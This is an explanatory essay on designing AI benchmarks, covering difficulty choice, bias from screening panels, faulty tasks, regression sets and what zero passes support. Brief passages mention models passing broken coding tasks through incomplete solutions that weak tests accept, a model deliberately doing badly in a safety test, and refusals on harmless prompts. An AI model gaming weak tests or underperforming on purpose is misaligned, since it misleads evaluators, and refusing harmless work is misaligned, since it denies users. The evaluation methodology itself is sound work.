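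Replacing many fairly easy items with a few hard ones makes a benchmark worse at separating models. With equal discrimination and no guessing, 40 items that the leading models pass half the time provide as much information as about 111 items that they pass 90% of the time. A benchmark with 400 of the easier items would therefore provide 3.6 times as much information as the 40 hard ones, even though a score of 90% looks close to saturation.

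The revised index spreads models out more. For example, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's effort setting from low to maximum, which lets it do more computation, now adds 20 points to its score instead of 10. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the increase is 29 points instead of 20. Each comparison uses the same model on both versions, so the wider spread must come from the change of tests. Some of the added spread may reflect different skills instead of harder questions, and a wider spread isn't more reliable if the error has grown as much.

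The new headroom is already shrinking. Claude Fable 5.2 came out two weeks after the revision and scores 65, seven points above the previous leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

### Choosing a starting score

A designer choosing a single level of difficulty can use progress on the Remote Labor Index as a rough guide. Suppose all the items are equally hard for the leading systems, and their odds of passing rise 27-fold while the benchmark is in use. If the best score starts at 50%, the benchmark is ideal at launch but needs about seven times as many items by the end for the same precision. If the best score starts at 2.5%, the benchmark needs ten times as many items at launch and almost no extra items at the end. The best compromise is a starting score of about 16%, which never requires more than about twice the ideal number of items.

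This calculation favours a benchmark that is hard but not impossible at launch. The designer still has to check that the systems' results differ on individual items, ideally with several runs of each, and aim for a higher starting score if the items are multiple-choice.

### Mixed difficulty and tiers

The designer can also mix difficulties, as many solver competitions do. In the first table of this section, the mixed benchmark needed about 430 items at launch, 70% more than the medium one. But that number hardly changed as the leading systems gained three units of ability. A mixed benchmark is the safer choice when nobody knows how fast the systems will improve.

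Reporting each difficulty tier separately helps when a combined score hides a difference between systems. HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but they scored 58% and 50% on knowledge. By an unpaired test, the knowledge gap is 2.5 standard errors, while the combined gap of 4 points is only 1.9, because the reasoning questions added noise without adding to the gap.

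These halves differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the result also depends on what the user cares about. Someone who needs a model for reasoning should treat the two models as tied. Designers should set difficulty tiers before seeing the scores, since some part of almost any benchmark will show a large gap by chance.

Dividing a benchmark into tiers also makes each tier's score less precise. If a designer divides 1,000 questions into four equal tiers, the standard error of each tier's score at 50% is 3.2 points, twice that of the whole benchmark. Each tier needs enough items to separate the systems it is meant for, which usually means having two or three tiers instead of many.

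Stricter scoring can make a benchmark harder without harder items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on easy prompts arranged in families of four. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

### Renewing a benchmark

Renewing a benchmark regularly lets its designer choose items for current systems instead of guessing what future ones will need. Akhtar and colleagues recommend this, along with deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. But new questions separate systems again only if they are hard and numerous enough. LiveBench and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench both add new problems, yet both had high saturation on Akhtar and colleagues' index.

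Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the best system scores 70%. The designer replaces 200 items that every leading system passes with 200 that none of them can pass yet. The best score falls to 50%, but the gaps between the leading systems stay the same, so the change is useful only for comparing later systems.

Scores from the old and new versions of such a benchmark aren't directly comparable, because the best system's score fell by 20 points without any change in the system. Designers can keep some items in both versions and use them to put the results on one scale, or run older systems on the new version. Artificial Analysis found that models scored two points lower on average on the revised AA-Omniscience index, with a median difference of 0.6. It has started a separate index to track progress over time.

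Renewing a benchmark requires a steady supply of good, hard questions, which are expensive. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Keeping a reserve of unpublished questions, as HLE's designers did, spreads the cost over several versions. The reserve should cover a range of difficulties, because designers can't know in advance which questions will separate the leading systems when a new version is needed.

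## How can choosing items by past results mislead?

Past results depend on which systems were tested, on chance in each run and on any mistakes in the items. Selecting items by those results can carry these effects into the new test and can also exclude whole kinds of item.

### Bias against the screening systems

Suppose models X and Y each pass 60% of 1,000 items, and whether X passes an item has nothing to do with whether Y does. A designer who wants a harder test keeps only the 400 items that X failed. X's recorded score on these is 0% and Y's is 60%, although the two models are equally good.

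Running X again corrects only the part of this that was due to luck. Suppose X always passes 400 of the original items, always fails 200 and passes the other 400 half the time. On the first run, it fails the 200 it always fails and about 200 others by chance. On a second run of those 400 failed items, it passes about half of the ones it failed by chance and scores about 25%, still far below Y.

Designers began screening items this way in the late 2010s, as language models caught up with people on existing tests. For SWAG, a 2018 set of common-sense questions, and its successor HellaSwag, they used models to remove questions that were too easy. For WinoGrande, in 2020, they used AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, removes the items that enough of them get right, and repeats until few such items remain. For ANLI, a test of whether one sentence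 follows from another, people wrote items while a model answered them, and had an incentive to make it answer wrongly.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 language models in turn to screen the items. On MNLI, which asks how two sentences are related, most of the models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

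When the screening model and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the two versions separately, so the bias wasn't limited to exact copies. The order of the other models also changed with the screening model. Some of that variation must be noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places.

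Newer benchmarks often use a panel of models to screen items. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out how this affects a panel member's score. Suppose a panel has four models and the designer keeps an item if fewer than half of them pass it. Model A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three passes. The designer then keeps the item if A fails it and drops it if A passes. Being on the panel can therefore never give A a higher score than it would have had if an outside model had taken its place.

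Li measured this penalty on randomly drawn panels of models. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it fell from 4.1 points with eight models to 0.4 with 96. On MMLU, it fell from 6.5 points with eight models to 1.0 with 64. The penalties with eight models are large, since neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often less than two points apart.

A bigger panel doesn't solve the problem of related models. On MMLU, having other models from the same line on the panel lowered a model's score by a further 0.25 to 1.26 points, and this effect didn't shrink in larger panels as the penalty for the model's own vote did. Related models outside the panel can also score lower. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line, models from that line outside the panel scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, than they did with a more varied panel.

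MMLU-Pro is a real case. Its designers removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and the Llama-2 line held four of the eight votes. Li had results on the original questions for five of the eight. On the questions that survived, these five lost 1.7 points more than other models of similar overall accuracy, and the loss for Llama-2-13b was 5.4 points. In 36 pairs of models, the order on the surviving questions was reliably the reverse of the order on all of them. Each time, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. (MMLU-Pro's designers also reviewed the questions after filtering, and the published data don't separate the two steps.)

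*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) kept the strongest models off its panel for this reason. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five mid-range models misjudged whether it was grammatical. The score is a correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement, and the best model reached only 0.36.

To measure the bias, Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on sentences that would have qualified without a given family's vote. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, which is a lot when the best score is 0.36. Two newer Grok models from xAI were also affected, although only an older Grok had been on the panel. Google and OpenAI also each had a model on the panel, but their families' scores barely changed.

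Some checks find no bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checked whether its questions favored the five model families that had helped to filter them. Only two of the five, Claude and GPT, stood out, and the study attributes this to their generally strong safety training. That is plausible, but the comparison group had only three models, and a strong family could do well even if the filtering penalized it.

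A varied panel spreads the bias more evenly. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used nine models, with no more than three from any one family, though two families still made up six of the nine. Designers can also leave the models they most want to compare out of the panel, as Burkert and colleagues did. If a panel member has to appear in the ranking, Li recommends reporting it and related models separately.

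Fresh runs also help. When Li chose BigCodeBench tasks from models' results with one style of prompt and scored the same models with another, the penalty fell from 4.1 points to 1.2. The remaining 1.2 points presumably came from tasks that the models fail consistently. Fresh runs would help less with M-GATE, because its panel ran at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time.

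### Selecting noise

Suppose 1,000 items have nothing to do with ability, and each of four panel models has a one-half chance of passing each item. On about 62 items, the two strongest models will pass and the two weakest will fail by chance. A designer searching for discriminating items would pick exactly those 62, because they separate strong models from weak ones perfectly in the recorded results. If the same four models were run again, the strong ones would be no more likely to pass those items than the weak ones.

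With twelve models instead of four, a useless item matches the right pattern only about once in 4,000 times. Running the four models three times each and requiring the same result every time protects just as well against lucky runs, but not against peculiarities of those four models. For example, a weak model might fail an item on every run because it misreads one symbol, and the item may still be useless for comparing other models.

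Mandujano Reyes tested selection with item parameters estimated from just twelve models. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how well different sets of items recovered the ranking of those models on the full collection. Tau is 1 if every pair of models is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right.

| Items | Most informative, by single best estimates | Most informative, averaged over uncertain difficulty | Random |
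|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With 200 items, selection based on the single best estimates put about 15 of the 66 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about four for random items. Mandujano Reyes argues that the reference ranking is easy to recover with any reasonable set of items because it comes from the same fitted model. That explains why random items did well, but not why the selected items did worse. One likely cause is noise in the estimates. Another is that items chosen to be informative at one level of ability may separate models poorly at other levels.

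As with CritPt's hard subset, selection can widen the gaps between systems without adding any evidence. Li cites a reanalysis of the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, which found no significant differences between neighbours in the ranking. Keeping only the tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved spread the scores out and swapped three pairs of neighbours, but the differences were still not significant. Each swap must have involved at least one of the other ten entries, whose results weren't used to select tasks, because the dropped tasks had added the same amount to every top-twenty score.

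A designer therefore has to test a selection on systems that were not used to make it. In the safety tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, only results from the second half of the panel showed that most of the selected items' apparent ability to separate systems was luck.

Dividing the models at random isn't always enough, because related models can end up on both sides of the split. Smola left out one family of models at a time, chose benchmarks using the rest, and predicted the missing family's scores on the benchmarks not chosen. On most collections, the predictions were less accurate than when families weren't separated. Results also varied widely between families. On a collection of tests for models that turn text into lists of numbers, the predictions explained 87% of the variation in one family's scores but only 32% in another's. The choice of benchmarks hardly changed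 when a family was left out, so the errors came mainly from how that family differed from the others.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* followed this stricter approach and checked its item difficulties on five models from four families absent from the panel.

### Faulty items

Faulty items tend to look very hard, as on Humanity's Last Exam. A broken test can make a task look hard just as a wrong answer key can. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Three engineers had reviewed every task in the benchmark before its release, but in the audit at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4%.

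The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the task description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that didn't use that name failed. The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so it can't show how much rarer such flaws are among easier tasks.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too in July 2026. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, the audit had two stages:

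1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task.

The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some instructions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks; the agents' figure was 4.1%.

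A model can still pass a broken task. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of faults only 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, or guessed what an overly strict test required.

A model may also solve a task because it remembers the answer. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. A task like this can sharply separate two models based only on what they saw in training.

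Selection can collect faulty items or remove them, depending on what the designer selects for. In the invented example below, each question has four options, and a model that doesn't know the answer picks one at random. The weak models know the answer to the easy question 20% of the time and the strong ones 90%. For the hard question, the figures are 0% and 30%.

| Question | Weak models pass | Strong models pass | Average | Strong minus weak |
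|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct key | 40% | 92.5% | 66% | +52.5 points |
| Hard, correct key | 25% | 47.5% | 36% | +22.5 points |
| Easy, wrong key | 20% | 2.5% | 11% | −17.5 points |

A designer looking for the hardest question would choose the one with the wrong answer key. Selecting for discrimination would rule that question out, because strong models give the right answer and are therefore marked wrong more often than weak models, which sometimes match the wrong key by chance.

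Fluid Benchmarking favours items with high discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues checked its choices against a version of MMLU in which reviewers had marked labelling errors. Tests of 100 random items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive tests of the same length. The underlying model doesn't allow negative discrimination, so an item like the one in the last row gets a value near zero and is almost never selected.

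AFLite, which selects for difficulty, had the opposite effect. In two of the datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered, five people had labelled each item. The stronger the screening model, the less those people had agreed about the items that remained. Some of these items may be difficult but sound, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. The study doesn't determine how many are of each kind.

Selecting items for discrimination can't detect faults that favour strong models, such as a test that only a model with a good memory can pass. Someone still has to read the items, especially the hardest ones.

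In M-GATE, the linguists' pay depended on their sentences fooling the models, so they had a reason to submit doubtful ones. Two other linguists reviewed each sentence without knowing which models it had fooled, and an objection from either excluded it. About 17% of the sentences failed this review. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine for MathArena, a regularly updated set of mathematics tests. A person checks every research question before it enters the set, and the team keeps looking for errors in the questions and in models' answers afterwards.

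### Lost coverage

A selected set can be free of errors and still leave out most of one kind of problem. Hoos and colleagues' procedure for selecting solver instances limits how many can come from one cluster of similar instances, but it sets no minimum. In their answer set collection, it selected only one instance from a cluster of 141. That cluster made up about a tenth of the 1,431 instances that remained after filtering, so its proportional share of a 300-instance set would have been about 30, and the limit would have allowed 15.

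Even on most of the clusters with few items in the selected set, clasp ran as well after tuning on that set as after tuning on the full collection.

Results varied more on some of the instances that the procedure had excluded entirely. On instances that were too easy, or whose features took too long to compute, the version of clasp tuned on the selected set ran anywhere from 300 times faster to ten times slower than the other version. On instances that were too hard, tuning on the selected set never made clasp worse and sometimes made it better.

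A tenfold slowdown hardly matters on an instance that takes one second, but it would push one that takes 90 seconds to the 15-minute cutoff. The easy group also contains over a quarter of the answer set instances, which is a large share. Hoos and colleagues set their threshold for excluding easy instances at 10% of the cutoff, but they advise using a lower one to exclude fewer of them.

Lost coverage can affect a ranking as well as a solver's settings. If a designer excludes a share W of the items, then, as Li notes,

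full gap = (1 − W) × gap on the kept items + W × gap on the excluded items

In an earlier example, systems A and B scored 75% and 50% on the 20% of items with mixed results. B would need to lead by only 6.25 points on the other 80% to tie A overall. Systems in the panel can't differ on those excluded items, because they all had the same results on them, but new systems can.

Li looked for such reversals in three published subsets of programming benchmarks: SWE-bench Lite, SWE-bench Verified and BigCodeBench-Hard. Some pairs of systems changed order, but no more often than in random subsets of the same size, and no single reversal was statistically reliable.

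Li did find a change in ranking on WN18RR, a benchmark whose gaps came from a fixed rule, not from past results. WN18RR tests programs that predict missing links between word meanings, and it includes 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings it could cover. When Li added the omitted meanings as possible answers, one of 15 pairs of methods changed places, but on only one of the two measures of accuracy. The change disappeared when Li gave less weight to rare meanings.

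A designer can check for the same problem by running the systems on a random sample of the excluded items. The formula gives the lead that would reverse the ranking, so the sample only has to be large enough to rule that lead out.

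## When are easy or unsolved items worth keeping?

A designer who only wants to rank systems can drop the items that every system passes or every system fails. But people may need those items when they use a benchmark to find errors, check reliability, predict performance in ordinary use or establish what no system can do yet.

### Wrong answers and regressions

Heisinger and colleagues excluded very easy formulas from the QBF Gallery's new set but note that such formulas are useful for testing whether a solver's answers are correct. One way to find a wrong answer is to compare it with other solvers' answers, which works only if another solver can solve the same formula. In the track for a more general kind of quantified formula, the organisers disqualified one solver because it produced differing results. The remaining four solved 290 formulas between them. Of these, 276 had answers from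 at least two solvers, while the other 14 had only one answer each and so could not be checked by comparison.

Easy items don't reveal every fault. The solver Yuck's invalid solutions, described earlier, appeared on instances that took another solver at least ten seconds.

Developers also use easy items to detect regressions, which are failures on tasks that an earlier version could do. Suppose a working version fails an easy item once in 1,000 attempts and a broken version fails it half the time. A failure is then 500 times as likely with the broken version as with the working one. If the working version fails a hard item half the time and the broken version fails it three quarters of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with the broken version. With 1,000 easy items, though, a working version still fails about one per run, so developers should repeat a failed item before looking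 for a cause.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without such tests find problems only after release, when fixing one failure can create others. A summary of the article on Tessl, a site for software developers, distinguishes capability tests, which start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should stay near 100%. A capability test moves to the regression set once an agent masters it. In its training material, Anthropic recommends running the regression set on a schedule and whenever the agent's configuration changes, and turning every incident in real use into a permanent test.

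*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for keeping a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, one of the programming benchmarks that OpenAI audited. The best system failed only four of its 642 tasks, but if a new version of an agent fails a task that all recent systems solve, its developers have a good reason to investigate.

### Reliability on simple work

People who use a system for simple work need to know how often it fails at that work, and hard items don't measure this. Kelly and colleagues used easy prompts in families of four and had 18 models attempt each prompt six times. They then estimated each model's chance of getting all sixteen attempts right if it tried each prompt in a family four times.

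| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Four out of four at one prompt | 97.5% | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| Sixteen out of sixteen in a family | 92.4% | 80.5% | 63.0% |
| At least one of the sixteen | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of passing on every attempt at every prompt, it would pass all sixteen attempts at a prompt only about 70% of the time. It actually does so much more often, because it fails a few prompts nearly every time and almost always passes the rest. We therefore learn little more about this model by repeating a prompt than we already know, but we do learn more by varying the prompt.

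These figures probably overstate how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in a screening panel had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, even after the researchers removed those that fewer than three of four people solved. The models mostly made different kinds of mistakes from people, with 73% of their wrong answers coming from misperceiving an image.

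Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for similar failures in samples from fifteen older benchmarks, after removing or correcting faulty questions. On 300 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, models of early 2025 made 10.1 errors on average before the cleaning and 5.2 after it, so about half the apparent errors were real. In one problem of this type, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out how many six-seat buses 4,422 students would need. It correctly found that they would fill exactly 737, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to eliminate such errors if researchers retire benchmarks once scores reach 90% to 95%.

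*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, a 2026 paper, proposes a measure called the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors. If a model multiplies every pair of whole numbers up to 50 correctly but gets a product involving 51 wrong, its horizon is 50. The measure can separate two models that would both score close to 100% on a random sample. But a single unusual error can determine the horizon, so it is a poor measure of typical performance.

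### The mix of work in ordinary use

*ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) is a benchmark library for algorithm selectors, programs that examine each instance and choose a solver for it. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of the 300 instances, while a perfect selector would have solved 92%. Bischl and colleagues argue that competitions are a poor test of selectors because organisers favour instances that are hard for existing solvers, to encourage new methods. In practice, users have a wide range of easy and hard instances.

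The mix of easy and hard instances matters because a selector spends time examining each instance before any solver starts. Suppose this takes 10 seconds, and an easy instance takes one second to solve. A hard instance takes 300 seconds with the best single solver, but 130 with the selector, including the time spent choosing a solver. If 95% of a user's instances are easy, the selector averages about 17 seconds and the single solver 16. A benchmark of only hard instances would make the selector look more than twice as fast, although this user would do slightly better without it.

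### Unsolved items as goals

Progress is easy to recognise when a system solves an item that no earlier system could. Heisinger and colleagues kept unsolved items in the QBF Gallery. Of the 330 submitted formulas they selected for two of the tracks, 45 remained unsolved, including all ten from one graph theory family.

An unsolved item is a better goal if someone has shown that it can be solved. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes visual tasks on which three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six language models scored 10.6%. All three people solved all five items that involved counting tangled loops, but none of the models solved any.

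Without such a check, the item may be faulty, like the broken programming tasks described earlier. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Every system tested on the old version had failed the same 18 tasks, but after the repairs all the leading systems solved 15 of them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in physics benchmarks, whose faults accounted for 63% of the error cases that experts audited.

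### What a run of zero passes supports

In a safety evaluation, a score of zero can be the most important result. For example, to decide what safeguards a model needs, a developer may test whether it can carry out a complete cyberattack. If every model fails, that is evidence that none of them can.

The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

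p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failures | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Five failures at counting tangled loops are therefore consistent with a success rate as high as 45%. Even 300 failures are consistent with a rate of 1%, and at that rate a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

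The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and represent the tasks of interest. Thirty attempts at each of ten tasks aren't equivalent to one attempt at each of 300 tasks. If a model solves each task either always or never, repeated attempts add no information, and failing all ten tasks still leaves an upper limit of 26% on the share of similar tasks it can solve.

The limit also applies only under the conditions of the test. A model might succeed with better tools or more time, and it might fail because it refuses or deliberately does badly. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts even on Kelly and colleagues' harmless prompts, so evaluators should record refusals separately from failed attempts. They should include some easier tasks that use the same tools and grading. If a capable model fails those too, the test may be faulty.

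The same calculation shows why a reliability test needs many easy items. A system that passes 300 of them in a row may still fail 1% of similar tasks. Showing that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes in a row.

### Comparing how systems solve an item

Two systems that pass the same item may solve it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a 2026 study, tests whether the transcripts of correct solutions reveal which models are more capable. The main experiment covered 16 language models from late 2025 and early 2026 on science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers followed these steps:

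1. Take models from the previous half-year as a reference panel, and call an item saturated if the panel's three strongest models all pass it.
2. Measure every model's ability on the remaining, harder items with an item response model.
3. Show a language model acting as judge two correct transcripts for the same saturated item, and ask which came from the more capable model.
4. Use comparisons within the panel to learn how the judge's choices relate to differences in ability, then estimate each new model's ability from its comparisons with the panel.

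This method, called pairwise judging, had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the panel's average ability. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. Scoring one transcript at a time, or using features such as its length, gave squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01.

The baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. In coding, the early 2026 models averaged about one unit of ability above their panel but differed little from one another, with a variance of about 0.11. Pairwise judging also had a squared error of 0.11 there, so giving all eight models their correct average might have worked about as well. The late 2025 coding models had a variance of about 0.62, and the judging error was only 0.17. That is better evidence that transcripts can separate models of the same generation.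 (Both comparisons are rough, because the variances come from abilities measured on all the items and the errors from abilities measured only on the harder ones.)

The researchers also tested the method on earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten periods. The largest failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in the study. The judge underestimated their abilities by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models but only 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error for the reasoning models to 3.37, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

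A judge may also reward style. In one example, it preferred the longer of two answers to a quantum physics question because that answer included a derivation, but it missed an error in it. Pairwise judging costs more than the other methods in the study, and commercial models often hide their reasoning. Pairwise judging may help evaluators notice differences on a saturated benchmark, but it can't yet replace harder items, especially when a new kind of model appears.

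### Time and cost

Time and cost are simpler to record. On the desktop tasks in OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied with GPT-6 Astra for the highest score, 91.6%, but cost $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for GPT-6 Astra.

Speed comparisons work best when they use only items that both systems solve. On one version of the QBF Gallery's formulas, the solver DynQBF solved 73 in an average of 53 seconds, while CAQE-PRE solved 219 in an average of 247 seconds. CAQE-PRE's average includes at least 146 formulas that DynQBF didn't solve, so these averages don't show that DynQBF is more than four times as fast.

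Easy items can also help developers choose the software around a model. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3's success rates with two agent programs, 96.0% and 97.5%, didn't differ significantly, but it used 1.3 million tokens (units of text) per solved task with the first program and 2.6 million with the second.

### Keeping these items cheaply

A designer can keep easy and unsolved items in separate sets, with their own scores and schedules, so they don't take up space in the ranking set. Easy items usually take few resources to run, so developers can run a small regression set after every change and a larger reliability test before each release.

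Unsolved items take longer to run than easy ones, so organisers can run a random sample. For the nearly 400 unsolved instances in Hoos and colleagues' answer set collection, a random 40 would take one solver at most ten hours. If a new solver fails all 40, it can probably solve no more than about 7% of the group, and the organisers can leave the rest for a later solver. Safety evaluators can less easily wait, because the first time a model passes may be the result they most need to know about. They should repeat their tests on every substantially stronger model.

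Separate scores also let users estimate performance on their own mix of work. Suppose a system passes 99% of easy items, 60% of the ranking set and none of the unsolved items. If 80% of a user's work resembles the easy items, 15% the ranking set and 5% the unsolved items, the expected pass rate is about 88%.
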